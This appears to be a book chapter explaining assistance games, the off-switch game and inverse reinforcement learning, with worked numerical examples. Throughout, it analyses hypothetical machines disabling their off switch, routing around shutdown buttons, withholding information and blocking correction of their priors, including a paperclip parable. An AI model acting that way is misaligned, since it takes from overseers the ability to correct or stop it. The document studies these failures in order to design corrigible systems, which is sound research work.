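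Even a perfect theorem about assistance games applies only to a machine that is actually playing one. Russell makes this point in *Human Compatible* about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's designers used an imperfect training process that rewarded winning, and the program doesn't always act as if winning were its purpose. When it calculates that it can't force a win, it picks moves more or less at random instead of setting traps. Russell concludes that discussions that begin "suppose that robot R has purpose P" can build intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines. AssistanceZero descends from the same family of programs. Its designers rewarded it for helping, and its behavior in the game fits that purpose well, but that doesn't establish what it would do in situations unlike those it trained on.

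## When uncertainty makes a machine accept being switched off

Russell's case that people could keep control of a capable machine relies heavily on one small assistance game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell also co-authored, uses it to work out when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. The machine, Robbie, has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the person, Harriet, for instance by disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can tell Harriet the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

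Let U be what the plan is worth to Harriet, counting Robbie switched off as 0. Harriet knows U, while Robbie has only probabilities for it. They share the payoff:

| Robbie's choice | If Harriet would allow the plan | If Harriet would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait for Harriet | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

### The gain from waiting

Suppose first that Harriet never makes a mistake. She allows the plan when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting always brings the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). If Robbie decides alone, it has only its average estimate, E[U], to go on. It acts if that average is positive and switches itself off if it is negative, which brings max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is the difference:

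Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the greater of E[U] and 0. If Robbie thinks the plan might be good and might be bad, the gain is strictly positive.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so Robbie would rather book than do nothing. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet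 prevents a booking worth −20 to her on average.

Robbie gains from letting Harriet decide only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched Robbie off 40 percent of the time, regardless of the hotel's quality, its expected payoff would fall from 10 to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it would have reason to protect itself from lightning. A machine that models Harriet's use of the switch as random in this way has the same reason to keep her away from it. A machine that is certain the booking is worth 10 does too, because it has nothing to learn from her and loses 10 whenever she stops it.

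### When Harriet makes mistakes

Now suppose that with probability p Harriet decides wrongly. She then refuses every good booking, which brings 0, and approves every bad one, which brings 0.4 × (−20) = −8 on average. Waiting is worth

(1 − p) × 18 + p × (−8) = 18 − 26p.

Acting at once is still worth 10, so waiting is better only if 26p is less than 8, which means Harriet is wrong less than about 31 percent of the time.

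The same calculation works for any set of beliefs under which acting looks better than doing nothing. Let G be the average benefit from good outcomes, counting bad ones as zero, and L the average harm from bad outcomes, counting good ones as zero. Waiting beats acting as long as p is below L / (G + L), which here is 8/26. The larger the expected harm is relative to the expected benefit, the higher p can be before Robbie does better by acting.

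If Robbie narrows its estimate to between 5 and 15, the average is still 10, but L is zero. If Harriet never makes mistakes, waiting for her brings 10, the same as acting. If she is wrong even 1 percent of the time, waiting brings 9.9, so Robbie should book without asking. The philosopher Sven Neth works through a case between these two in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), where the range is −10 to 90, so the robot is 90 percent sure that the booking is a good idea.

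| Robbie's range for U | Act at once | Wait, if Harriet is never wrong | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An error in this sense can have causes other than bad judgment. Neth points out that Robbie might mishear a "yes" as a "no", and that people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Robbie only needs to consider how often the answer it gets fails to match Harriet's real preference.

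A single error rate is crude, because people are usually more careful when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality, and found that Robbie's choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave Harriet a probability of allowing the plan that rises smoothly with its value:

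1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β makes Harriet more erratic. With β = 10, she would refuse a booking worth 10 about 27 percent of the time, but one worth 40 only about 2 percent. Over the range from −40 to 60, she would be wrong in about 14 percent of cases, and waiting would still be worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes but was equally likely to make them whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth about 14.5. The smooth curve is also optimistic in assuming that Harriet notices large harms more reliably than small ones. A plan with a large but well-hidden flaw would break that assumption.

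For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an exact expression for the gain from waiting:

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that Harriet overrules Robbie's best guess, and s measures how steeply her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value. The first term is what Robbie gains because her choice depends on the plan's value, and it grows with Robbie's uncertainty. The second is what Robbie would expect to lose if the switch worked at random.

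Making a machine as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a Robbie that ignored good evidence about Harriet would often propose the wrong plan. In simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more plans to choose from. Deference is not always desirable either. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

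As with the call about dinner, asking is worthwhile only if the gain from it outweighs the inconvenience to Harriet. That gain is 8 for the first hotel and only 0.5 in Neth's case. Robbie therefore defers least on routine decisions that it is nearly sure about. People would want an assistant to behave this way if its confidence is justified, but the model gives them no protection if it isn't.

### Fully updated deference

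In the off-switch game, Harriet's decision is the only evidence Robbie can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this as an important limitation. If Robbie had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In the hotel example, suppose Robbie could work out exactly what the booking is worth to Harriet, U, by reading her old travel diaries. It would then book only when U is positive, which has an expected value of 18, the same as waiting for a Harriet who never makes mistakes. If she is wrong 10 percent of the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 15.4. As long as reading the diaries lowers the expected value by less than 2.6, Robbie does best to keep her from interfering, read them and act on what it finds.

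Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have developed this into a general objection to Russell's approach. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine with three hypotheses about what people want. It starts acting on the first and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that the first was wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

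Suppose Robbie would achieve 100 by acting on the right hypothesis, 0 by acting on the wrong one, and 50 by compromising between them. If Robbie shuts down, people will pursue what they really want, less efficiently than Robbie could, and achieve 70. Guessing also achieves 50 on average, so shutting down looks best. This is the original argument for deference, and it works even though people are worse at the job than the machine. But Robbie can also stay on, find out which hypothesis is right and then achieve 100, which is 30 more than if it shuts down.

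Designers can't keep a machine deferential by giving it uncertainty it can never resolve. Robbie defers only because it thinks people's behavior depends on what they want, so it can also learn what they want by watching them. If it thought their behavior was unrelated to what they want, it would have no reason to let them decide. Once the evidence runs out, Robbie averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as though it had a fixed objective. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself from the start. It also has a reason to stop people from editing its prior, because a new prior would lead it to a different final objective.

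If one of the two hypotheses is true, Harriet gets 100 instead of 70, so she is better off than if Robbie had let her switch it off. The danger comes when all three hypotheses are false. She then presses the switch because she can see that Robbie's plans are terrible, but Robbie takes this as evidence for one terrible plan over another. People want an off switch mostly for cases like this, in which the designers made a mistake they didn't notice.

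*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the objection with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The humans try to shut it down, arguing that otherwise it will never be sure of the color. It asks them for their favorite color, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The blog's writer also put the objection to Russell and published his exchange with Yudkowsky.

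Russell replied that this machine is completely certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its designers gave every objective except colored paperclips a probability of zero. In his view, the story adds nothing to the familiar point that a machine with a fixed objective doesn't want people to switch it off. He also argued that "stay on and keep observing" is itself a plan. If that plan could do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, the machine has the usual reason to propose it and wait for an answer. He saw no problem with the plan if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

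Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking. He expects that, under any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the average of the machine's remaining hypotheses would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. If the rule were perfect, nobody would need to stop the machine, but it still wouldn't let its programmers correct even a line of its code.

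Russell also said that a small error in the prior might be tolerable. If the best objective the machine can learn still gives people 99.9 percent of the possible utility, they will probably be much better off than without its help. That is true, but it assumes that designers can get that close, which Yudkowsky denies. Russell's point about observing is stronger. Staying on against Harriet's wishes differs from quietly watching her, because she may care a great deal about whether she can stop her own machine. In the numerical example, if Robbie estimates that overruling her lowers her utility by more than 30, it should shut down. But Robbie will count that loss only if its hypotheses include it.

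Rohin Shah and colleagues have defended assistance games on the related ground that a single policy governs both learning and acting, so the machine can keep asking questions as it works. This makes the machine less likely to switch suddenly from obeying people to taking control. It could still do so gradually, because it asks only while it expects the answers to be useful enough to justify asking.

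Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell is right unless a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that they can no longer correct, in which case Yudkowsky is right. This seems the right way to frame the dispute.

### Mistakes the machine does not know about

Several researchers have built such mistakes into the models to see what happens. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case with two equally likely kinds of Harriet. A risky plan is worth 2 to one and −50 to the other, while a safe plan is worth 1 to both. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers put a plus where there should be a minus. If they did, Robbie calculates that the risky plan is worth 54 to the second Harriet and rates it best for both, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

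No order can change Robbie's plan, because both hypotheses recommend the same one. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help either, because Robbie calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carries on. A faulty Robbie will meet the second Harriet 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the game can yield in all the other cases.

The theorem about waiting doesn't apply here because it assumes that Robbie's probabilities are correct. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button." If the programmers hard-wire Robbie to obey a shutdown order, Harriet can ask for the safe plan and switch Robbie off if it does anything else. The payoff is then 1 when Robbie works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if Robbie can find a route to its goal that avoids the place where the button works, a faulty Robbie will take it,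 and the average payoff is negative again.

Rewarding Robbie for shutting down creates new problems. If the reward is large, Robbie shuts down even when its objective is correct, and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what Robbie would otherwise expect to get, its choice depends on tiny side effects. Robbie leaves the button alone if bypassing it would be slightly worse for its objective, but bypasses it if, for example, the button's parts would be useful elsewhere. Carey prefers a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, which would have no incentive to remove or bypass the module. He thinks assistance games could describe such a system, but his paper doesn't construct one.

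*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied obedience to orders in general. If the robot's model is correct, obeying every order is best only when the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by inferring what the human wants and sometimes disobeying, and this advantage is eventually larger when the human is less rational. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that really are best.

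This can go badly if the robot's model of what people want is wrong. Suppose Robbie judges three ways of rearranging a room by only two features, light and quiet. The first makes both worse by one unit, the second changes neither, and the third improves both by one unit. Harriet orders the second because the third is too expensive. No combination of weights on light and quiet makes the second option the best outright, so Robbie never follows the order. In simulations with ten features, robots that were missing some features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines too many features rather than too few.

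They also found that the theoretically optimal robot can be a risky choice. It updates a full set of probabilities, and may act differently if it misjudges how rational people are. A robot that picks the preferences that make the observed orders most likely acts the same even if it makes that mistake, at least when people's errors follow the smooth curve described above. It is also at least as likely as any other robot of this type to obey the first order it receives.

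This suggests a test. Robbie obeys, say, the first ten orders no matter what, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. With a good model, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, Robbie is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did almost no harm when they weren't. Carey replied with a case the test can't catch, in which Robbie can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. Robbie predicts Harriet's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down.

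### When each knows something the other does not

So far, we have assumed that Harriet knows everything that matters about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Russell, dropped this assumption and kept the others: Harriet is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty, and both players want the same thing.

In their example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only Robbie knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it brings 0:

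| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If Robbie always waits, Harriet knows only the version number. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The overall average is 1. They do better if Robbie runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Harriet then knows that a request means modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best solution, and in it Robbie bypasses Harriet half the time even though she is perfectly rational.

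If Robbie could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in every case, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever Robbie can tell Harriet everything it has observed, there is a best solution in which it always waits. Conversely, if Harriet can tell Robbie everything she has observed, there is an equally good solution in which Robbie never waits, so open communication solves the problem of the files but doesn't determine who should be in charge.

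Partial improvements can reduce Harriet's control. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, Robbie always waits if Harriet can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, in the best solution Robbie runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but Harriet has less control. Giving Robbie less information can also make it wait less often. In games designed for the purpose, even letting Robbie send one extra message can take it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

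Robbie's waiting is partly a signal in these games, as Harriet's one paperclip and one staple were in the office-supplies game. But the odd results don't depend on that signal. Garber and colleagues also studied a Harriet who draws no conclusions from being asked, which is probably closer to how most people would behave, and found that better information could still make Robbie wait less. It could even lower the average payoff, which would give Robbie a reason to withhold information from her.

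If the payoffs capture everything Harriet cares about, then by definition Robbie bypasses her in these solutions only because it is better for her. Garber and colleagues argue that payoffs in a model usually leave something out, so designers may want to give up some measured payoff for more control. They leave open how often such cases occur outside specially built examples. But a very capable machine would probably know many things that its owner doesn't, so the original assumption that Harriet is fully informed is least plausible for the machines that worry Russell most.

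### Machines that choose by other rules

The off-switch theorem also assumes that Robbie maximizes expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to one that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximizes expected utility, and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding.

Neth argues that real machines might not meet these conditions. Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a machine can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead it into a bad choice. A machine that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer ignorance. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is too hard to compute in general, so a sensible machine would allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly.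 A machine that allows for this will, in some situations, maximize expected utility by turning down free information.

These arguments are weaker against the original game than they first appear. If Harriet never errs and her switch really cuts the power, waiting is at least as good as acting for every possible value of U, so even a very cautious Robbie should wait. Robbie doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly either, because Harriet makes the decision. The decision rule matters when her answers can be wrong, or when Robbie hears her answer and then decides for itself.

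Neth points out the difference between those two arrangements. With the range from −10 to 90 again, and answers that are wrong 2 percent of the time, Robbie is willing to hear Harriet's answer but not to be bound by it. Letting her decide is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Robbie will book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for Russell's project of building provably beneficial machines. Strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real machines, while little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to apply widely. Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying preferences correctly, but if deference depends on the machine's prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead. Neth grants that a machine might still defer nearly always, but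 a single refusal could be irreversible, and he sees no good reason to assume that refusals would be rare.

### Options that Harriet cannot compare

Harriet may also seem less reliable than she is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the off-switch game so that Robbie learns Harriet's preferences from examples of her choices. In 1,000 simulations, Robbie saw 30 imperfect choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A version of Robbie that kept only its best estimate never deferred, but versions that tracked their uncertainty did, even when they calculated it only roughly.

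The usual way of collecting such examples makes people choose one of two options. But Harriet may have no overall preference between a job near her parents and a better job abroad, because she cares about both family and work and has no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Her preferences are then *incomplete*. She is not indifferent, since a small pay rise at either job wouldn't decide it for her. If someone makes her choose, her answer may change from one day to the next.

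Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine which assumes people can compare any two options will take these reversals for mistakes. In the off-switch game, Robbie defers less to people who make more mistakes. If Robbie believed that the hotel booking was worth between −40 and 60 and estimated Harriet's error rate at 35 percent from her answers about jobs, it would stop asking her about hotels. The proposed remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare two options, and to have the machine learn several utilities for each person instead of one. Robbie could then distinguish hard choices from mistakes.

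This removes one source of false evidence against Harriet, but her real mistakes remain, and so do the gaps in Robbie's hypotheses. For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The machine should rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every other consideration, so that no amount of success at its task could make up for disobeying. Ordinary utilities can't express this, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty for disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use ranked utilities, in which the machine considers its task only when choosing between options that do equally well on shutdown.

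Ranking obedience strictly above useful work would stop Robbie from trading obedience for a better hotel. But when Robbie is unsure whether it will receive an instruction correctly, the ranking would require it to give up any amount of useful work to make missing one even slightly less likely. For example, it might spend the whole day checking that the switch still works.

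## Learning what people want from what they do

In the off-switch game, Robbie's choice depends on how often Harriet's answers match her real preferences. To estimate that, Robbie has to tell her mistakes apart from her preferences, but it can observe only what she does.

### Many rewards for one behavior

Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward from behavior in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed the observed behavior was optimal, and the algorithms search for a reward that would make it so.

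According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind: modeling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a reward function with which it could do a task well itself. Copying the behavior would be more direct, but a reward function is often a much shorter description, and it carries over to new situations. If Robbie knows that a driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything, it can predict what she will do on a road where it has never seen her drive.

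Many rewards can fit the same behavior. Suppose Harriet walks to work through the park, although the main road is just as quick. Any reward that ranks the park at least as high as the road explains this. So does a reward of zero for everything, because every route is then optimal. Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy*. They proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behavior from the alternatives, which rules out zero but can exaggerate preferences. If rewards may range from −1 to 1, this rule on its own gives the park 1 and the road −1, even if Harriet only slightly prefers the park.

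Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of Harriet's utilities, or adding 10 to each, leaves every choice the same. Watching her in more situations removes some of the remaining ambiguity. If she takes the road when it rains, Robbie learns that she cares more about staying dry than about the trees. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof from 2022 that watching an expert in sufficiently different environments yields a reward that works in new ones, even if it isn't exactly the expert's own. But this approach assumes that the person is good at getting what she wants.

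### Mistakes that look like preferences

Russell illustrates the problem with two people playing chess. The loser must have made a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that saw the move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose. In a 2019 interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell made the same point about Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom AlphaGo defeated. Lee surely wanted to win but couldn't calculate the winning moves. Without some model of what people can and can't work out, a machine will treat their mistakes as preferences and help them lose.

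The usual model is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which extends the smooth curve from the off-switch game to any set of options. The probability that Harriet chooses an option a is proportional to

e^(β × U(a)),

where U(a) is the option's utility to her. With two options, A and B, this gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

The number β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the better option. (The off-switch formula divided by β instead of multiplying by it, so a larger β there meant more mistakes.)

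Suppose a café charges the same for tea and coffee, and Harriet orders tea 80 percent of the time. The formula then implies that tea is worth ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β, or about 1.39 / β, more to her than coffee. Suppose also that value is measured in dollars and her true β is 0.5. Robbie has to order for her at another café, where tea costs $1.50 more than coffee.

| β that Robbie assumes | Inferred advantage of tea | What Robbie orders |
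|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $13.86 | Tea |
| 0.5 (correct) | $2.77 | Tea |
| 2 | $0.69 | Coffee |

If Robbie overestimates how reliably Harriet's choices reflect her preferences, it reads too much into her occasional coffees and concludes that she hardly minds which drink she gets. It then saves her $1.50 but causes her a loss of $2.77. If it underestimates her reliability, it would pay up to $13.86 extra for a cup of tea.

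All three versions of Robbie infer that Harriet prefers tea, so a wrong β distorts the estimated strength of her preference but not its direction. If β were wrong by the same factor for all her choices, and Robbie had no other measure of preference strength, such as prices, the error would only rescale its estimates of her utilities and would not change its decisions. But people make some choices more carefully than others, so using a single β for all of Harriet's choices will exaggerate some preferences relative to others.

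Repeated errors do more damage, because they can also reverse the direction of the preference that Robbie infers. Suppose Harriet would rather be asleep by eleven, but on nine nights out of ten she looks at her phone until one. Robbie considers two hypotheses, that she prefers sleep by one unit or that she prefers the phone by one unit, and treats them as equally likely at first. With β = 1, each night on the phone multiplies the odds in favor of the phone by e, about 2.7, and each early night divides them by the same number. After ten nights the odds are e⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1, for the wrong hypothesis. If Robbie assumes that she is much less reliable, with β = 0.1, the odds after ten nights are only about 2.2 to 1, but more evidence of the same kind still makes Robbie more certain of the wrong hypothesis, and after a hundred nights the odds are again nearly 3,000 to 1.

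A missing term in the model can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues study an assistant that suggests changes for a user to accept or reject. Their version of the formula subtracts the work of checking a suggestion from its value. If a change is worth 3 to the user and checking it has a penalty of 4, the user will reject it about 73 percent of the time, taking β as 1. A machine whose model left out the checking would infer from the same rejections that the change is worth −1.

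People may also have false beliefs about what they are judging. Suppose Harriet gives a program 10 points, a version with an obvious security hole 4 points, and a version with a hole she doesn't notice 10. If Robbie thinks she saw everything, she will seem to mind holes only sometimes. If Robbie knows what she could see, it can infer that a hole lowers a program's value to her by 6 points, so the third program is worth only 4 to her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses similar examples to show that a machine can sometimes recover the right reward from a mistaken evaluator. To do so, it has to know how she forms her beliefs, which is a demanding condition.

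Robbie also needs to know which options Harriet was considering. Russell pointed out on the podcast that he could have stopped answering questions and started trading stocks on his phone. He didn't, but we learn little from this about how he feels about stocks. He had agreed to the interview because he had written a book, and within that commitment he was only choosing what to say next. People make nearly all their choices inside nested commitments like these because nobody could plan every muscle movement for the rest of their life. A machine that compares each action with everything the person could physically have done will infer preferences about options the person never considered.

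### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that Robbie can't learn Harriet's preferences and her typical mistakes together just by watching her, however long it watches.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her intelligence, habits and biases. If π is her actual policy, then a pair (p, R) explains her behavior whenever p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) explains π, namely the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

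To be generous to Robbie, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows π completely. It can predict what Harriet would do in any situation, so further observation can't help. Suppose she waters her tomatoes every evening except Friday, when she forgets. At least three readings fit perfectly:

| Reading | What Harriet wants | How she chooses | What Robbie should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
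| Rational | Exactly what she does, dry Fridays included | Takes the best action | Leave the tomatoes dry on Fridays |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of what she does | Takes the worst action | Stop her watering on the other six days |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |

In the rational reading, the reward is 1 for whatever Harriet does and 0 for everything else. The anti-rational reading negates both the reward and the planner, and the two minus signs cancel. In the indifferent reading, every reward is 0. A neighbor would give a different explanation from all three, that Harriet wants tomatoes and has a bad memory for Fridays.

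When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair that explains Harriet's behavior has to contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The three readings in the table consist of π plus a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum, and a preference for simplicity can't rule them out. It also can't distinguish the neighbor's explanation from its exact reverse, in which Harriet hates tomatoes and gets everything backward, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

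They prove this much for programming languages in which those few instructions are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. Their main evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details and identify which count as errors. People disagree about that between cultures and within them, and even one person's view can change a little later.

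The second principle doesn't solve this problem for Robbie. If Robbie gives a reward function and its reverse the same probability, every action has an expected value of zero. Robbie also loses its reason to defer to Harriet, because it estimates a 50 percent chance that she will choose the opposite of what she wants. It stopped asking her about the hotel at an error rate of only 31 percent.

### Assumptions that break the tie

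People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions are partly about what counts as acting sensibly, and they see the theorem as a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". They hope that a small set of normative assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data.

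Discussing the paper on the podcast, Russell imagined that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had secretly wanted to lose every game, but his decision-making was also reversed, so he kept playing the best move he could find. His apparent delight at winning would be misery, also reversed. Russell recognized this as an old puzzle, which he associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on *radical interpretation*, and said, "It doesn't worry me."

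He argues that such readings make the word "preference" meaningless. If a chess player can checkmate in one obvious move but resigns instead, every time, it makes no sense to say that the player wants to win. Similarly, if people choose $1,000 over a lump of coal, it would be "daft" to insist that they prefer coal and keep making mistakes. Russell therefore assumes what he calls *minimal rationality*, meaning that when a choice is obvious, people generally make it. A machine can start with these obvious cases and use them to interpret harder ones.

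This is a good answer to the anti-rational and indifferent readings, but it is also a normative assumption, and Russell accepted that he and Armstrong didn't radically disagree. How much a machine can infer from one such assumption remains in dispute. It is enough to establish that Kasparov wanted to win, but not what Harriet wants when she picks up her phone at eleven, though that decision is as easy as choosing between coal and money. If Robbie applies minimal rationality there, it concludes that she prefers the phone. To conclude the opposite, it needs to know that tired people often do things they would rather not do.

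Psychology can supply some of this knowledge. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, built models of people who plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to the near future, and used them to infer people's biases and preferences together. Each bias that researchers add is another assumption about what counts as a mistake, though one supported by considerable research.

Another source is people's behavior when the machine already knows what they want. Suppose Robbie offers Harriet pairs of vouchers that differ in value by a dollar, and she takes the better one 62 percent of the time. The formula gives β ≈ 0.5, the value Robbie needed at the café, provided that she orders tea about as carefully as she picks vouchers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inference from behavior can be "highly brittle" when the model of the person is wrong, and recommends collecting this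 kind of data. Earlier researchers had used such data to fit a model of the person's errors. In one driving task, they estimated people's skill from the fact that nobody wants to hit obstacles. *Supervised Reward Inference* instead proposes training a system to infer reward directly from behavior, without such a model. Either way, a human has to make the normative assumption by saying what the reward was in the training examples.

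Harriet can also tell Robbie that she keeps meaning to go to bed earlier. Her speech is behavior too, so the theorem covers it, and a reversed Harriet would say the opposite of what she means. But once Robbie assumes that people mostly mean what they say, one remark can outweigh a hundred nights of watching her. Robbie still has to interpret the remark, though. Russell recalled a program by his late colleague Robert Wilensky that answered questions about the Unix operating system. Someone who asks it to free up disk space doesn't want it to delete every file. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

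Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, which only four tens can beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot and think, based on his confidence, that he will. She makes the same call either way, but an observer who could read the calculation behind it would know which she wanted. To read it in a human brain, the observer would first have to establish which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

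### People who are still finding out

So far Harriet has known what she wants, even when she acted against it, but often she won't know. Russell's example is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried one, so he doesn't know whether he would like it.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how to help someone in this position. In their simulations, a person has four options and 50 rounds. Each option gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise gives nothing, and the person doesn't know the probabilities at the start. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot picks that option or another, and the person sees the resulting reward. The robot never sees the rewards.

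A robot can go wrong by mistaking a person's early experiments for settled tastes. Suppose Harriet's first durian is overripe. If she always asks for whatever has been best so far, she won't ask for durian again, and a robot that serves what she asks for most often will never bring her one. Chan and colleagues proved that a person and robot acting this way can stay stuck on a worse option forever. They also simulated five strategies the person might use to learn. When the robot assumed that the person already knew the best option and only occasionally made mistakes, the person did worse with its help than without it under four of the five strategies. Under three of them, the robot's estimate of the payoffs after five suggestions was worse than its initial estimate.

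When the robot had the right model of how the person learned, it helped with all four of the strategies that left much room for improvement. In a version where the robot could choose before the person did, it first gave the person a sample of every option, then let the person choose and watched, and finally settled on the apparent favorite.

The person who learned best alone wasn't always the easiest to help. A person who repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because they never settle on one option, but each of their suggestions shows the assistant whether the previous round was a win or a loss. With help, this strategy fell only 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, nearly matching the best unaided strategy, which fell 3.2 short. All of these people were simulated, and some wrong models of how they learn made the results worse, so a real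 assistant would need to know how real people explore.

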